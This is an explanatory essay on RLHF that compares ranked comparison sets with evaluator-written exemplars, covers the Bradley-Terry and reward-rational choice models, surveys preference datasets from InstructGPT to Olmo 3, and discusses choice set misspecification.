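# Choosing the alternatives that human evaluators compare in RLHF

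## What evaluators choose between

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, because most people can still read two answers and pick the one they prefer. RLHF turns a large number of these picks into a training signal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release in 2022. RLHF is now one component of "post-training", the methods that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. AI-written judgements have replaced some of the human ones, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

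The developer decides what evaluators choose between. Evaluators usually see a few responses to one prompt. They could instead write the response they would most like to see, which the developer would treat as their choice among all possible responses. Either way, the developer has to draw conclusions about responses, prompts and people that were not part of the evaluation, and how accurate those conclusions are depends partly on what the options were.

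### RLHF in three steps

The process starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has trained on example answers. Suppose a user gives this model the prompt "My neighbour's dog barks every night. What should I do?" and the model, run four times, produces four responses. In short they come to this:

- A: Talk to the neighbour, who may not know that the dog barks.
- B: Leave a friendly note at the neighbour's door.
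- C: Keep a log of the noise and file a complaint with the city.
- D: Buy earplugs and a white-noise machine.

In the first step an evaluator, often a paid contractor, picks the best response or ranks all four. The responses the evaluator sees form the comparison set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had each evaluator rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise choices (A over B, A over C and so on), and a ranking of nine contains 36.

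The second step fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it takes in a prompt together with one response and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. It assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

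P(y₁ preferred to y₂ on x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If A's reward is one point higher than D's, the formula predicts that evaluators prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, θ, so that the choices evaluators really made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the loss

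L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r))]

where y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and E is the average over all comparisons in the data. Take an evaluator who chose A over D. A reward model that puts A one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that comparison, and one that puts D one point ahead incurs 1.31, so training pushes the scores toward the evaluator's order.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of all four responses would change no prediction. The evaluator's choices therefore determine how far A's reward is above D's, but not whether the four responses are good as a group. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen response in the data is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct in any global sense, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong.

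The third step trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy generates responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The full objective also contains a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

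Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and a larger β keeps them closer together. Developers need this penalty because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Without the penalty, language models often produce nonsensical text, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

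### What could count as an alternative

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) discusses which alternatives evaluators choose between. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and any problem in it starts with a list of alternatives, the options over which people hold preferences. In a mayoral election the list is obviously the candidates, but for a language model the paper considers several possible lists.

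The most complete list of alternatives would contain every possible setting of the network's parameters. Each setting determines how the model responds to every prompt, which is what the developer has to decide. Conitzer and colleagues dismiss this option as "conceptually intractable". The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, and nobody can look at two lists of 175 billion numbers and tell which will give better advice. Conitzer and colleagues also want feedback to be natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable for training. Rankings of networks based on their weights would be usable for training, but they would be neither natural to give nor informative about people's values.

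Most RLHF instead uses a small, explicit set of responses to one prompt, written by people or generated by a model. Ranking A to D is natural, and the formulas above show how to train on the ranking, but how informative it is depends on which responses are in the set. The evaluator might have most liked an answer that recommends logging the barking for a week, then having a friendly talk, and complaining only if the talk fails. They can't express that preference by ranking A to D.

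One remedy is to count all possible responses as alternatives. The evaluator then expresses a preference by writing the preferred response, which this literature calls an exemplar. Developers already collected such texts. For example, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write answers for the model to imitate before evaluators compared any responses. Conitzer and colleagues propose interpreting these texts as choices from all possible responses.

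*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) has been cited to support the claim that exemplars can reveal preferences. The paper uses the 2016 Brexit referendum to argue against fixed menus. British voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, though some arrangement in between might have had much more support. Fish and colleagues asked people for their opinions in their own words and used a language model to predict how each person would rate any statement, including statements that nobody had yet written. This supports the open menu more than it supports exemplars, because the participants described their views on one policy question, abortion, and were not trying to write the statement they would most prefer.

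Evaluators could also compare probability distributions over responses. A language model's responses already vary by chance, so evaluators could be asked whether they prefer a model that always gives answer A or one that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for this on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side. They also suspect that people would find distributions hard to compare. Their workaround is for evaluators to keep comparing single responses while a voting rule turns their preferences into a distribution. Letting people compare one type of object while the procedure selects another is useful in other cases too.

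The paper's one reservation about exemplars is that they do not address how to generalise beyond a single prompt. An evaluator who writes the ideal answer to the question about the dog has chosen among all answers to that question only. Comparison sets seem to have the same limitation, since A, B, C and D also answer one question. A choice between whole networks would cover every prompt, but evaluators cannot make that choice by inspecting parameters.

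### Putting the prompt into the definition

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, instead define an alternative as a prompt-response pair. The question about the dog together with answer A is one alternative, and a request for a pancake recipe together with a recipe is another. They explain in a footnote that although evaluators compare responses to the same prompt, the aim is a reward function that can score any prompt-response pair.

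They contrast this with an election, where the candidates are fixed and finite, voting theory often assumes that each voter ranks all of them, and the count must produce one or a few winners. RLHF samples alternatives from an infinite space. Each evaluator sees a small part of that space, and only a few evaluators see any given sampled alternative. The process must still produce a score for every alternative, including those no evaluator has seen.

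A rating of that kind is possible only if alternatives have something in common. Dai and Fleisig represent each alternative with a list of d numbers, which stand for features of the text, and each evaluator with a list of d weights. The evaluator's reward for an alternative is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If the evaluator's choices about the dog suggest a heavy weight on advice to talk things over first, that weight also raises the score of similar advice about a noisy colleague.

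Dai and Fleisig explicitly assume that all alternatives are commensurable, meaning that any two can reasonably be compared, even answer A and the pancake recipe. Evaluators in standard RLHF never make such a comparison, and it is not clear what they would base it on. Conitzer and colleagues thus define alternatives by what the evaluator does, whereas Dai and Fleisig define them by what the reward model has to do. The two definitions do not really compete. RLHF has to use the comparisons that evaluators make to infer how the reward model should score all alternatives.

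### Unseen responses, unseen prompts, unseen people

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a reward model has to generalise: from the responses that evaluators judged to other responses, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the evaluators to the wider population of users.

Even when the prompt stays the same, the policy will produce answers about the dog during the third step of RLHF that no evaluator has ranked, and the reward model must score them all. This becomes harder as training goes on. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model is typically inaccurate on responses unlike those in its data, and that the policy tends to move toward such responses. The usual remedy is to have evaluators judge the policy's latest responses.

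InstructGPT offers early but loose evidence about new prompts. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It is unclear how much of this came from the evaluators' choices, because the model also learned from written demonstrations and started with what GPT-3 had learned from the internet.

Ouyang and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models can predict the choices of new people. They split their evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the evaluators they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Any two evaluators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The drop for the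 left-out group is small, but all the evaluators belonged to one team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test. How well the method works for users with other backgrounds and views is a much larger question, and Ouyang and colleagues say that it needs more work.

Choosing between comparison sets and exemplars involves a trade-off between the richness of feedback and its efficiency, which Casper and colleagues count among the limitations that RLHF cannot fully overcome. In the barking dog example, ranking A to D is quick. The developer knows exactly which responses the evaluator compared, and learns something about the poor ones as well as the good ones, which matters because the reward model will have to score poor responses too. But the ranking covers only four of an unlimited number of possible responses, and the developer, or the developer's model, picked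 them.

An exemplar can introduce an answer that nobody thought to show the evaluator. If it really is the evaluator's favourite among all possible responses, we learn that they prefer it to all the others, but not whether they prefer A to D. Writing an exemplar also takes more time and skill than comparing responses. According to Lambert, one of the main reasons preference data works is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

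People also probably choose only among the responses that come to mind, not among all possible ones. Choice set misspecification occurs when a learner is wrong about which options a person chose from. Casper and colleagues raise this problem for evaluators who must pick a label from a list that is too short. It can also arise when the learner assumes a list that is too long. Suppose the city runs a free mediation service for neighbours. An evaluator who has never heard of it will not write an answer that recommends it, and a learner that treats the exemplar as a choice among all possible responses will wrongly conclude that the evaluator prefers the exemplar to an answer recommending mediation.

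## What training datasets and pipelines have put before evaluators

Modern RLHF began with comparisons of video clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The method was meant for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. For example, one simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and hardly anyone could have steered its joints to demonstrate one. Exemplars were therefore less practical than they are for tasks most people can do, such as writing an answer about a barking dog.

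The two clips generally started from different states. One might begin with a robot on its back and the other with a robot already running, so the contractor's preference could reflect the starting state as well as what the agent did next. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They accepted it because they did not want to assume they could reset the system to any state. Their agents still learned most of the tasks. If the starting state counts as the prompt, the contractors were comparing responses to different prompts, which is called a cross-prompt comparison.

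This obstacle does not arise with text, since a language model can answer the same prompt any number of times. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave contractors the opening of a passage, or a document to summarise, and asked them to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. They do not separately justify using a shared prompt, but they explain that they showed four options because reading and understanding the prompt takes effort, and more options spread that effort further. The same reasoning counts against comparing responses to different prompts, since a contractor would have to read two prompts to make one choice.

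A choice among four needs a more general formula than the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y_b chosen on x) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

The sum runs over all the options, and with only two options the formula is Bradley-Terry. The choice shows that one response beat three others, but not how those three compare. The choices were also noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other about the best of four roughly 60% of the time, but with the contractors only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Random picking would give 25% agreement.

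### Pairs or longer lists

InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses yield many comparisons per prompt, but those comparisons overlap. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training data at the expense of accuracy on new comparisons. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saves computation because the reward model processes each response only once. A reward model still probably learns less from 36 pairs on one prompt than from 36 pairs on different prompts.

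Meta collected more than a million paired comparisons for its Llama 2 models. It chose pairs mainly because they allowed for the greatest variety of prompts, according to *Llama 2* (2023). To vary the responses too, Meta drew the two from different versions of the model and changed the setting that controls randomness. Like Ziegler and colleagues, Meta was trying to get the most out of evaluators' time. Showing several responses to each prompt makes sense when prompts are long, while pairs leave more time for new prompts if the data covers too few kinds.

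Anthropic collected its pairs in conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote a message to a model, saw two responses, chose the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The crowdworkers' choices therefore affected which prompts came next, and nobody compared answers to a follow-up question about a response they had rejected.

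For Anthropic's data on harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, which moved conversations in a more harmful direction. Anthropic came to believe that this had made it hard to train models that were both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others let evaluators choose the more beneficial response. The dataset has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For a third of all these comparisons, the system generated candidates, usually 16, and showed evaluators only those that an earlier reward model had scored highest.

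### Editing the chosen response

Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that evaluators could edit responses as well as compare them. They made only limited use of their own contractors' written answers in the reward model, shifting its scores so that these answers averaged zero.

Meta let annotators edit responses as well as compare them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators saw two responses, each from a different model, and rated how strongly they preferred one. They could then improve the preferred response by rewriting it or telling the model what to change. For a portion of the data, this produced a three-way ranking, with the edited response first, the chosen response second and the rejected response last. When Llama 3 was learning to use tools such as a search engine, annotators chose between two messages, or edited one of them if both had major problems.

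Suppose an evaluator prefers answer A, which recommends talking to the neighbour, and edits it to add advice to log the barking for a week first. The developer learns that the evaluator prefers the edited answer to both original ones, which an exemplar written from scratch would not show. But the evaluator started from A and probably considered only answers close to it, so the edited answer is weaker evidence of the evaluator's favourite among all possible responses.

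NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project separates comparing responses from editing them. For the comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two responses to each, using two of 17 models. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale. They could also say that neither response was valid, and NVIDIA removed every pair that even one person rejected in this way. Removing these pairs makes sense for training a reward model on differences between responses, but it also discards the cases in which an evaluator found both responses unacceptable. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs.

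The edits come from a companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (2025), also by Wang, Zeng and colleagues. One group of annotators wrote feedback on responses, and another group revised 14,461 of them using that feedback. NVIDIA left out responses that most annotators had found perfectly helpful, because editors could not meaningfully improve them. It also left out those that most had found unhelpful, because editors would have had to start again. NVIDIA classed an edit as bad if the editor followed their own opinion of what the response needed instead of the feedback. The edited responses reflect other people's suggestions rather than what the editor would most like to read, so they are not exemplars in Conitzer and colleagues' sense.

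### Pipelines that need fewer human judges

Two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human judges. More recent pipelines combine pairs judged by humans, pairs judged by models, and pairs whose winner the developer decides in advance.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a reward model for a family of reasoning models on 82,000 pairs of responses. About 46,000 of the pairs had human judgements, from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor. For the rest, they paired a good response from a weaker model with a bad response from a stronger one, so that the reward model could not simply learn to prefer the stronger model's style. One way they got a bad response was to have the stronger model answer a slightly changed prompt, then treat its answer as a response to the original. For the question about the neighbour's dog, the rejected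 response might be an excellent answer about how to stop one's own dog from barking.

The preference stage of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The developers took 200,000 prompts from existing collections and generated two responses to each (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The response from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, always counts as chosen, and the one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B always counts as rejected, so no person or model compares the two. The developers had found that training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but that the contrast with bad responses was still useful.

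There is some evidence that this shortcut loses little. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), on which the Olmo 3 recipe builds, reports that training on pairs from a larger and a smaller model gave comparable results whether the pairs were labelled by model size or by GPT-4o, except on one chat benchmark. Size may be a reasonable guide to which of two mathematical arguments is better, but it is a much worse guide to whether people would rather talk to the neighbour or complain to the city, because that depends on what they value and not on the model's ability.

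The newest open recipe relies on judgements that others collected. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model without commissioning any new human annotation. The RLHF stage comes last because its reward is the easiest to exploit. It takes its prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data and its rewards from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. People contributed to that reward model both directly and through model judges. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), these judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples.

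| Dataset or pipeline | Source of prompts | Responses compared | Source of responses | Could people edit or write? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | None (clips start from different states) | 2 clips | The agent in training | No | Contractors |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Books, news and online posts | 4 | Versions of GPT-2 | No | Contractors |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Customers and contractors | 4 to 9 | Mostly GPT-3 after training on written answers | Wrote answers separately | Contractors |
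| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | Crowdworkers | 2 per turn | Anthropic's own models | No | Crowdworkers |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Annotators | 2, sometimes plus an edited one | Several of Meta's models | Edited the chosen response | Annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Chatbot users | 2 | 17 models | Other annotators edited some | 3 to 5 annotators |
| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | Chatbot users, for the HelpSteer pairs | 2 | HelpSteer's models and two DeepSeek models | No | Annotators for about 46,000 pairs, nobody for the rest |
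| Olmo 3 Think, preference stage, 2025 | Existing prompt collections | 2 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No | Nobody (the larger model always wins) |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF stage, 2026 | Anthropic's crowdworkers of 2022 | No new comparisons | The policy in training | No | An existing reward model |

Research on reward models also still uses pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 pairs, a fifth of which come with critiques derived from human ones. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) starts from public preference data, has a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, judge every pair again, and discards the pairs where the model disagrees with the existing label. This removes mistakes, but probably also some pairs on which human and model preferences really differ.

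### What a larger set costs a model judge

A person who ranks nine responses can read each of them once and put them in order. A model judge that compares two responses at a time has to go through all 36 pairs. Developers often show each pair in both orders, because model judges tend to favour responses in a particular position. This doubles the total to n(n − 1) judgements for n responses, or 12 for four responses and 72 for nine.

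To build a Chinese preference dataset, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had 65 models answer each prompt. That gives 2,080 pairs, or 4,160 judgements if each pair is judged in both orders. To save money, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the responses into five groups of similar ones and kept one from each, which reduced the judgements to 20 per prompt. Scoring every response separately would have taken 65 judgements, but in preliminary experiments the model judges often gave similar responses identical scores.

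Model judges thus made it practical to generate many more responses than any person would read, but the judge still sees only a small set, which an algorithm now selects. GPT-4 also had unusual influence in this case because it wrote the prompts for the main dataset, always supplied one of the five responses, and made the final judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* warns that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses.

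Jin and colleagues checked the judgements by having three doctoral students label 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 79% to 89% of the time, so on this measure it did about as well as another person. The six model judges agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time, so a second model judge adds less independent information than a second person would.

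Larger sets of responses appear later in training, where scoring each response separately takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. In the RLHF stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model gives each one a score, which takes eight judgments instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Training then favours the responses that score above the average of the eight. Olmo 3 similarly has a model judge score single responses to open-ended chat prompts from 0 to 1. Such scores are not always reliable on new prompts. NVIDIA found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse, so it reused prompts from that data.

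### What the records leave out

These reports are good evidence of what developers found practical. Meta, for example, could collect a million pairs and have annotators edit responses in the same task. The reports are much weaker evidence that a particular comparison set made a model better. In Rufus-Air, the RLHF stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, but that stage introduced the prompts, the reward model and the extra training together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

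A recipe that works for one model can also fail for another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models used for Olmo 3 Think, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These pairs raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 0.17 points, compared with 3.18 points for an older mix of preference data from the Olmo project. The Olmo 3 models are several times larger, so this doesn't show that the recipe failed for them, but Olmo 3's success is not enough reason to copy it.

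The strongest models are mostly missing from this record. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Anthropic's publications after 2022 gave no further information on how it selected prompts. They also did not state the amount of preference data, although Anthropic mentioned adding some in languages other than English for Claude 2. Chang and colleagues complain more generally that developers disclose least about the post-training details another team would need. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, but the hiring does not show whether these specialists compared responses, edited them or wrote their own.

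## A single model for comparisons and exemplars

A learner can interpret comparisons, edits and written examples with the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating every piece of human feedback as a choice that the person made, more or less reliably, because it led to a high reward. They were writing about robots, which people give feedback in many ways, such as comparing two paths, demonstrating a path or switching the robot off.

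The learner first has to specify the choice set, the options the person chose from. This set is explicit when someone compares two paths, because both are on the screen, but implicit when someone demonstrates a path. For demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues assume that the set contains every path the person could have demonstrated. They call the whole model reward-rational implicit choice.

The learner also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. For example, it can translate switching a robot off into a path on which the robot stops and stays where it is. In language model training, responses need no translation, whether the evaluator picks or writes them. If an evaluator wrote an instruction such as "be friendlier to the neighbour", the grounding function would have to map it to the responses that comply with it.

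With a choice set C and a grounding function ψ, the probability that the person chooses option c is

P(c chosen from C) = exp(λ · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(λ · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number λ describes how reliably the person picks options with a high reward. At zero they choose at random, and the larger λ gets, the closer they come to always choosing the best option.

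Suppose an evaluator answers the question about the barking dog by choosing A (talk to the neighbour) over B (leave a note). The formula becomes

P(A chosen from A and B) = exp(λ · r(x, A)) / [exp(λ · r(x, A)) + exp(λ · r(x, B))]

which is the Bradley-Terry model when λ is 1. If the evaluator writes A as an exemplar instead, the formula becomes

P(A written) = exp(λ · r(x, A)) / Σ exp(λ · r(x, y))

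where the sum runs over every response y that the evaluator could have written. The numerators are identical, so the only difference between a comparison and an exemplar is which responses appear in the denominator.

An example in Jeon and colleagues' paper shows how much the learner's inference depends on which options are in the denominator. A robot crosses a room that has a rug in the middle and a goal on the far side. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the learner learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates a path to the goal, the learner also infers that the goal is good, because the person could have demonstrated a path that went elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues call implicit choice sets risky because that inference depends entirely on options that the learner only assumes the person had.

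### An example with three answers

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the question about the dog: A, B and C (log the noise and complain to the city). An evaluator can rank them in six ways, and the learner initially assigns each ranking the same probability. For simplicity, suppose also that evaluators always choose the available option they rank highest.

| Evaluator's order, best first | Fits "A over B" | Fits "A out of all three" |
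|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| A, C, B | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No |
| B, A, C | No | No |
| B, C, A | No | No |
| C, B, A | No | No |

A comparison of A with B leaves three possible orders of the three answers, with a one in three chance that C is the evaluator's favourite. An exemplar leaves only two orders, both with A as the favourite, so it is more informative, provided that the evaluator considered all three answers.

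Now suppose the evaluator's true order is C, A, B, but they don't know the city takes complaints about noise. They write A because it is the better of the two answers they thought of. If the learner interprets this as a choice from all three answers, it rules out the true order. Interpreting it as "A over B" would have been correct, but the learner has no information showing that B was the only other answer the evaluator considered.

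Allowing for noisy choices reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In an example where the best answer has a reward of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0, and λ is 1, the true order C, A, B starts with a probability of 17%. This rises to 24% if the learner interprets the evaluator's choice as "A over B", but falls to 12% if the learner interprets it as "A out of all three". Under the second interpretation, more data increases the error. After ten exemplars that all recommend A, the learner considers C, A, B about 22,000 times less likely than A, C, B, even if none of the ten writers had ever thought of C.

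Even when the learner is right about the choice set, it can't learn how B and C rank from exemplars that recommend A, however many it sees. It could learn this from a single comparison of B with C.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for people who choose without error. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and ask which weights remain possible after each type of feedback. With unlimited feedback, comparisons always leave a smaller range of possible weights than demonstrations, because comparisons can also rank the poor options. With only five pieces of feedback in a small simulated grid, demonstrations left the smallest range, since each one rules out many alternatives. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a simulated learner choose which type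 of feedback to request. Demonstrations were most useful early, and comparisons were better for refining the reward later.

The proof does not fully apply to RLHF. Larian and colleagues allow comparisons between paths with different starting points, which for a language model would mean comparing responses to different prompts. But in their grid example, unlimited comparisons between paths with the same starting point still left a smaller range than unlimited demonstrations. They also assume that the demonstrator chose the best possible path, so their results do not cover the evaluator who never thought of C.

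### When the learner assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

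Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter, which is unrelated to answers A and B, is A if the person's choice set contains the best option and B if only the learner's assumed set does. The number is 1 if the assumed set is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if each set contains options that the other lacks. B1 is impossible because an assumed set that is too small contains nothing that the person's set lacks.

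They leave out cases in which the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the learner would then detect the error and could switch to a safe default. A learner whose assumed set contains every possible response cannot detect an error this way, because no exemplar can fall outside the set.

To see how much each class of error matters, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person and a robot in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, which contained varying amounts of lava. The robot started in one corner and had up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It was given the goal's value but had to infer the penalties for lava and for each step. For each class, the researchers randomly generated 24 pairs of choice sets, six per grid. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted the demonstration twice, once assuming the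 person's true choice set and once assuming the wrong one.

The researchers then counted the robot as overconfident if the wrong set produced a more concentrated belief about the reward than the correct set did, and as underconfident if it produced a more spread-out belief. They also had the robot plan a path from each belief and measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. Regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes leads by chance to a better path.

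| Class | Assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some options missing, others wrongly added | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some options missing, others wrongly added | No | No clear direction | 2.059 |

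In the example with three answers, assuming too many options made the learner too confident, but here it usually had the opposite effect. Both are possible when choices are noisy. Suppose an evaluator writes a short, friendly answer. If the learner assumes that the only alternative was a long, friendly answer, it will conclude that the evaluator likes short answers. If it assumes that a short, unfriendly answer was also available, a liking for friendliness explains the choice equally well, so the learner becomes less sure.

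The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. B3 had by far the highest mean regret, but one of its 24 runs accounts for about half of the total. B3 is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one such case, the person had only bad paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. All the other paths in the robot's assumed set were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred a preference for long paths through lava, the opposite of what the person wanted.

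Classes A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, which Freedman and colleagues explain with a theorem. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the true one or the assumed one, the expected regret is zero. This is because any reward the robot loses by assuming the first set when the second is true is matched by an equal gain from the reverse mistake.

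Neither condition is likely to hold for exemplars. An evaluator who would have written C if they had thought of it makes a different choice from each set. And a learner that assumes the evaluator chose from all possible responses always errs in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel out.

Freedman and colleagues built a more realistic case in a fifth grid. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. When the person demonstrated a long path through some lava, the robot wrongly inferred that they had rejected the lava-free path. Regret was 0.666, nearly three times the mean for B2. The robot was also underconfident, with an entropy change of −0.614.

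Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That seems reasonable if the alternative is to leave out options the person considered. But the robot also assumed too large a set in the fifth grid, where one extra path was enough to mislead it. The experiments are better evidence of which errors are possible than of how often they occur, since most of the choice sets were random and all of the people were simulated.

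### Fine-tuning as a choice among all responses

For a language model, the denominator for an exemplar has far too many terms to add up. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of just 100 tokens. Computing such sums has long been a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes estimating this sum as the main computational challenge of a standard method.

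Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on exemplars, avoids the problem. It adjusts the policy to make each exemplar y_e more probable by minimising the loss

L(θ) = −log π_θ(y_e | x)

The loss contains no reward and no alternatives, but it follows from the choice model in a few steps. Set λ to 1 and take the negative logarithm of the exemplar's probability:

−log P(y_e written) = −r(x, y_e) + log Σ exp(r(x, y))

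If the reward of each response is the logarithm of its probability under the policy, r(x, y) = log π_θ(y | x), then exp(r(x, y)) is π_θ(y | x). The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the second term is zero and the fine-tuning loss remains. The result also follows from an equation in Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, when the score is the log-probability and the paper's temperature parameter is 1.

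Supervised fine-tuning is therefore maximum likelihood under the all-responses interpretation if evaluators choose according to the formula and the reward can be any function that the policy's log-probabilities can express. For other values of λ, the reward is log π_θ(y | x) divided by λ. As with comparisons, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities.

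A developer can also fine-tune without accepting any of this, because the same loss trains the policy to predict what evaluators write, whatever their reasons. The assumption about the choice set matters once the developer treats the policy's probabilities as evidence of what evaluators prefer. A policy that rarely recommends complaining to the city may accurately predict what evaluators write but not what they would choose if they saw all the options.

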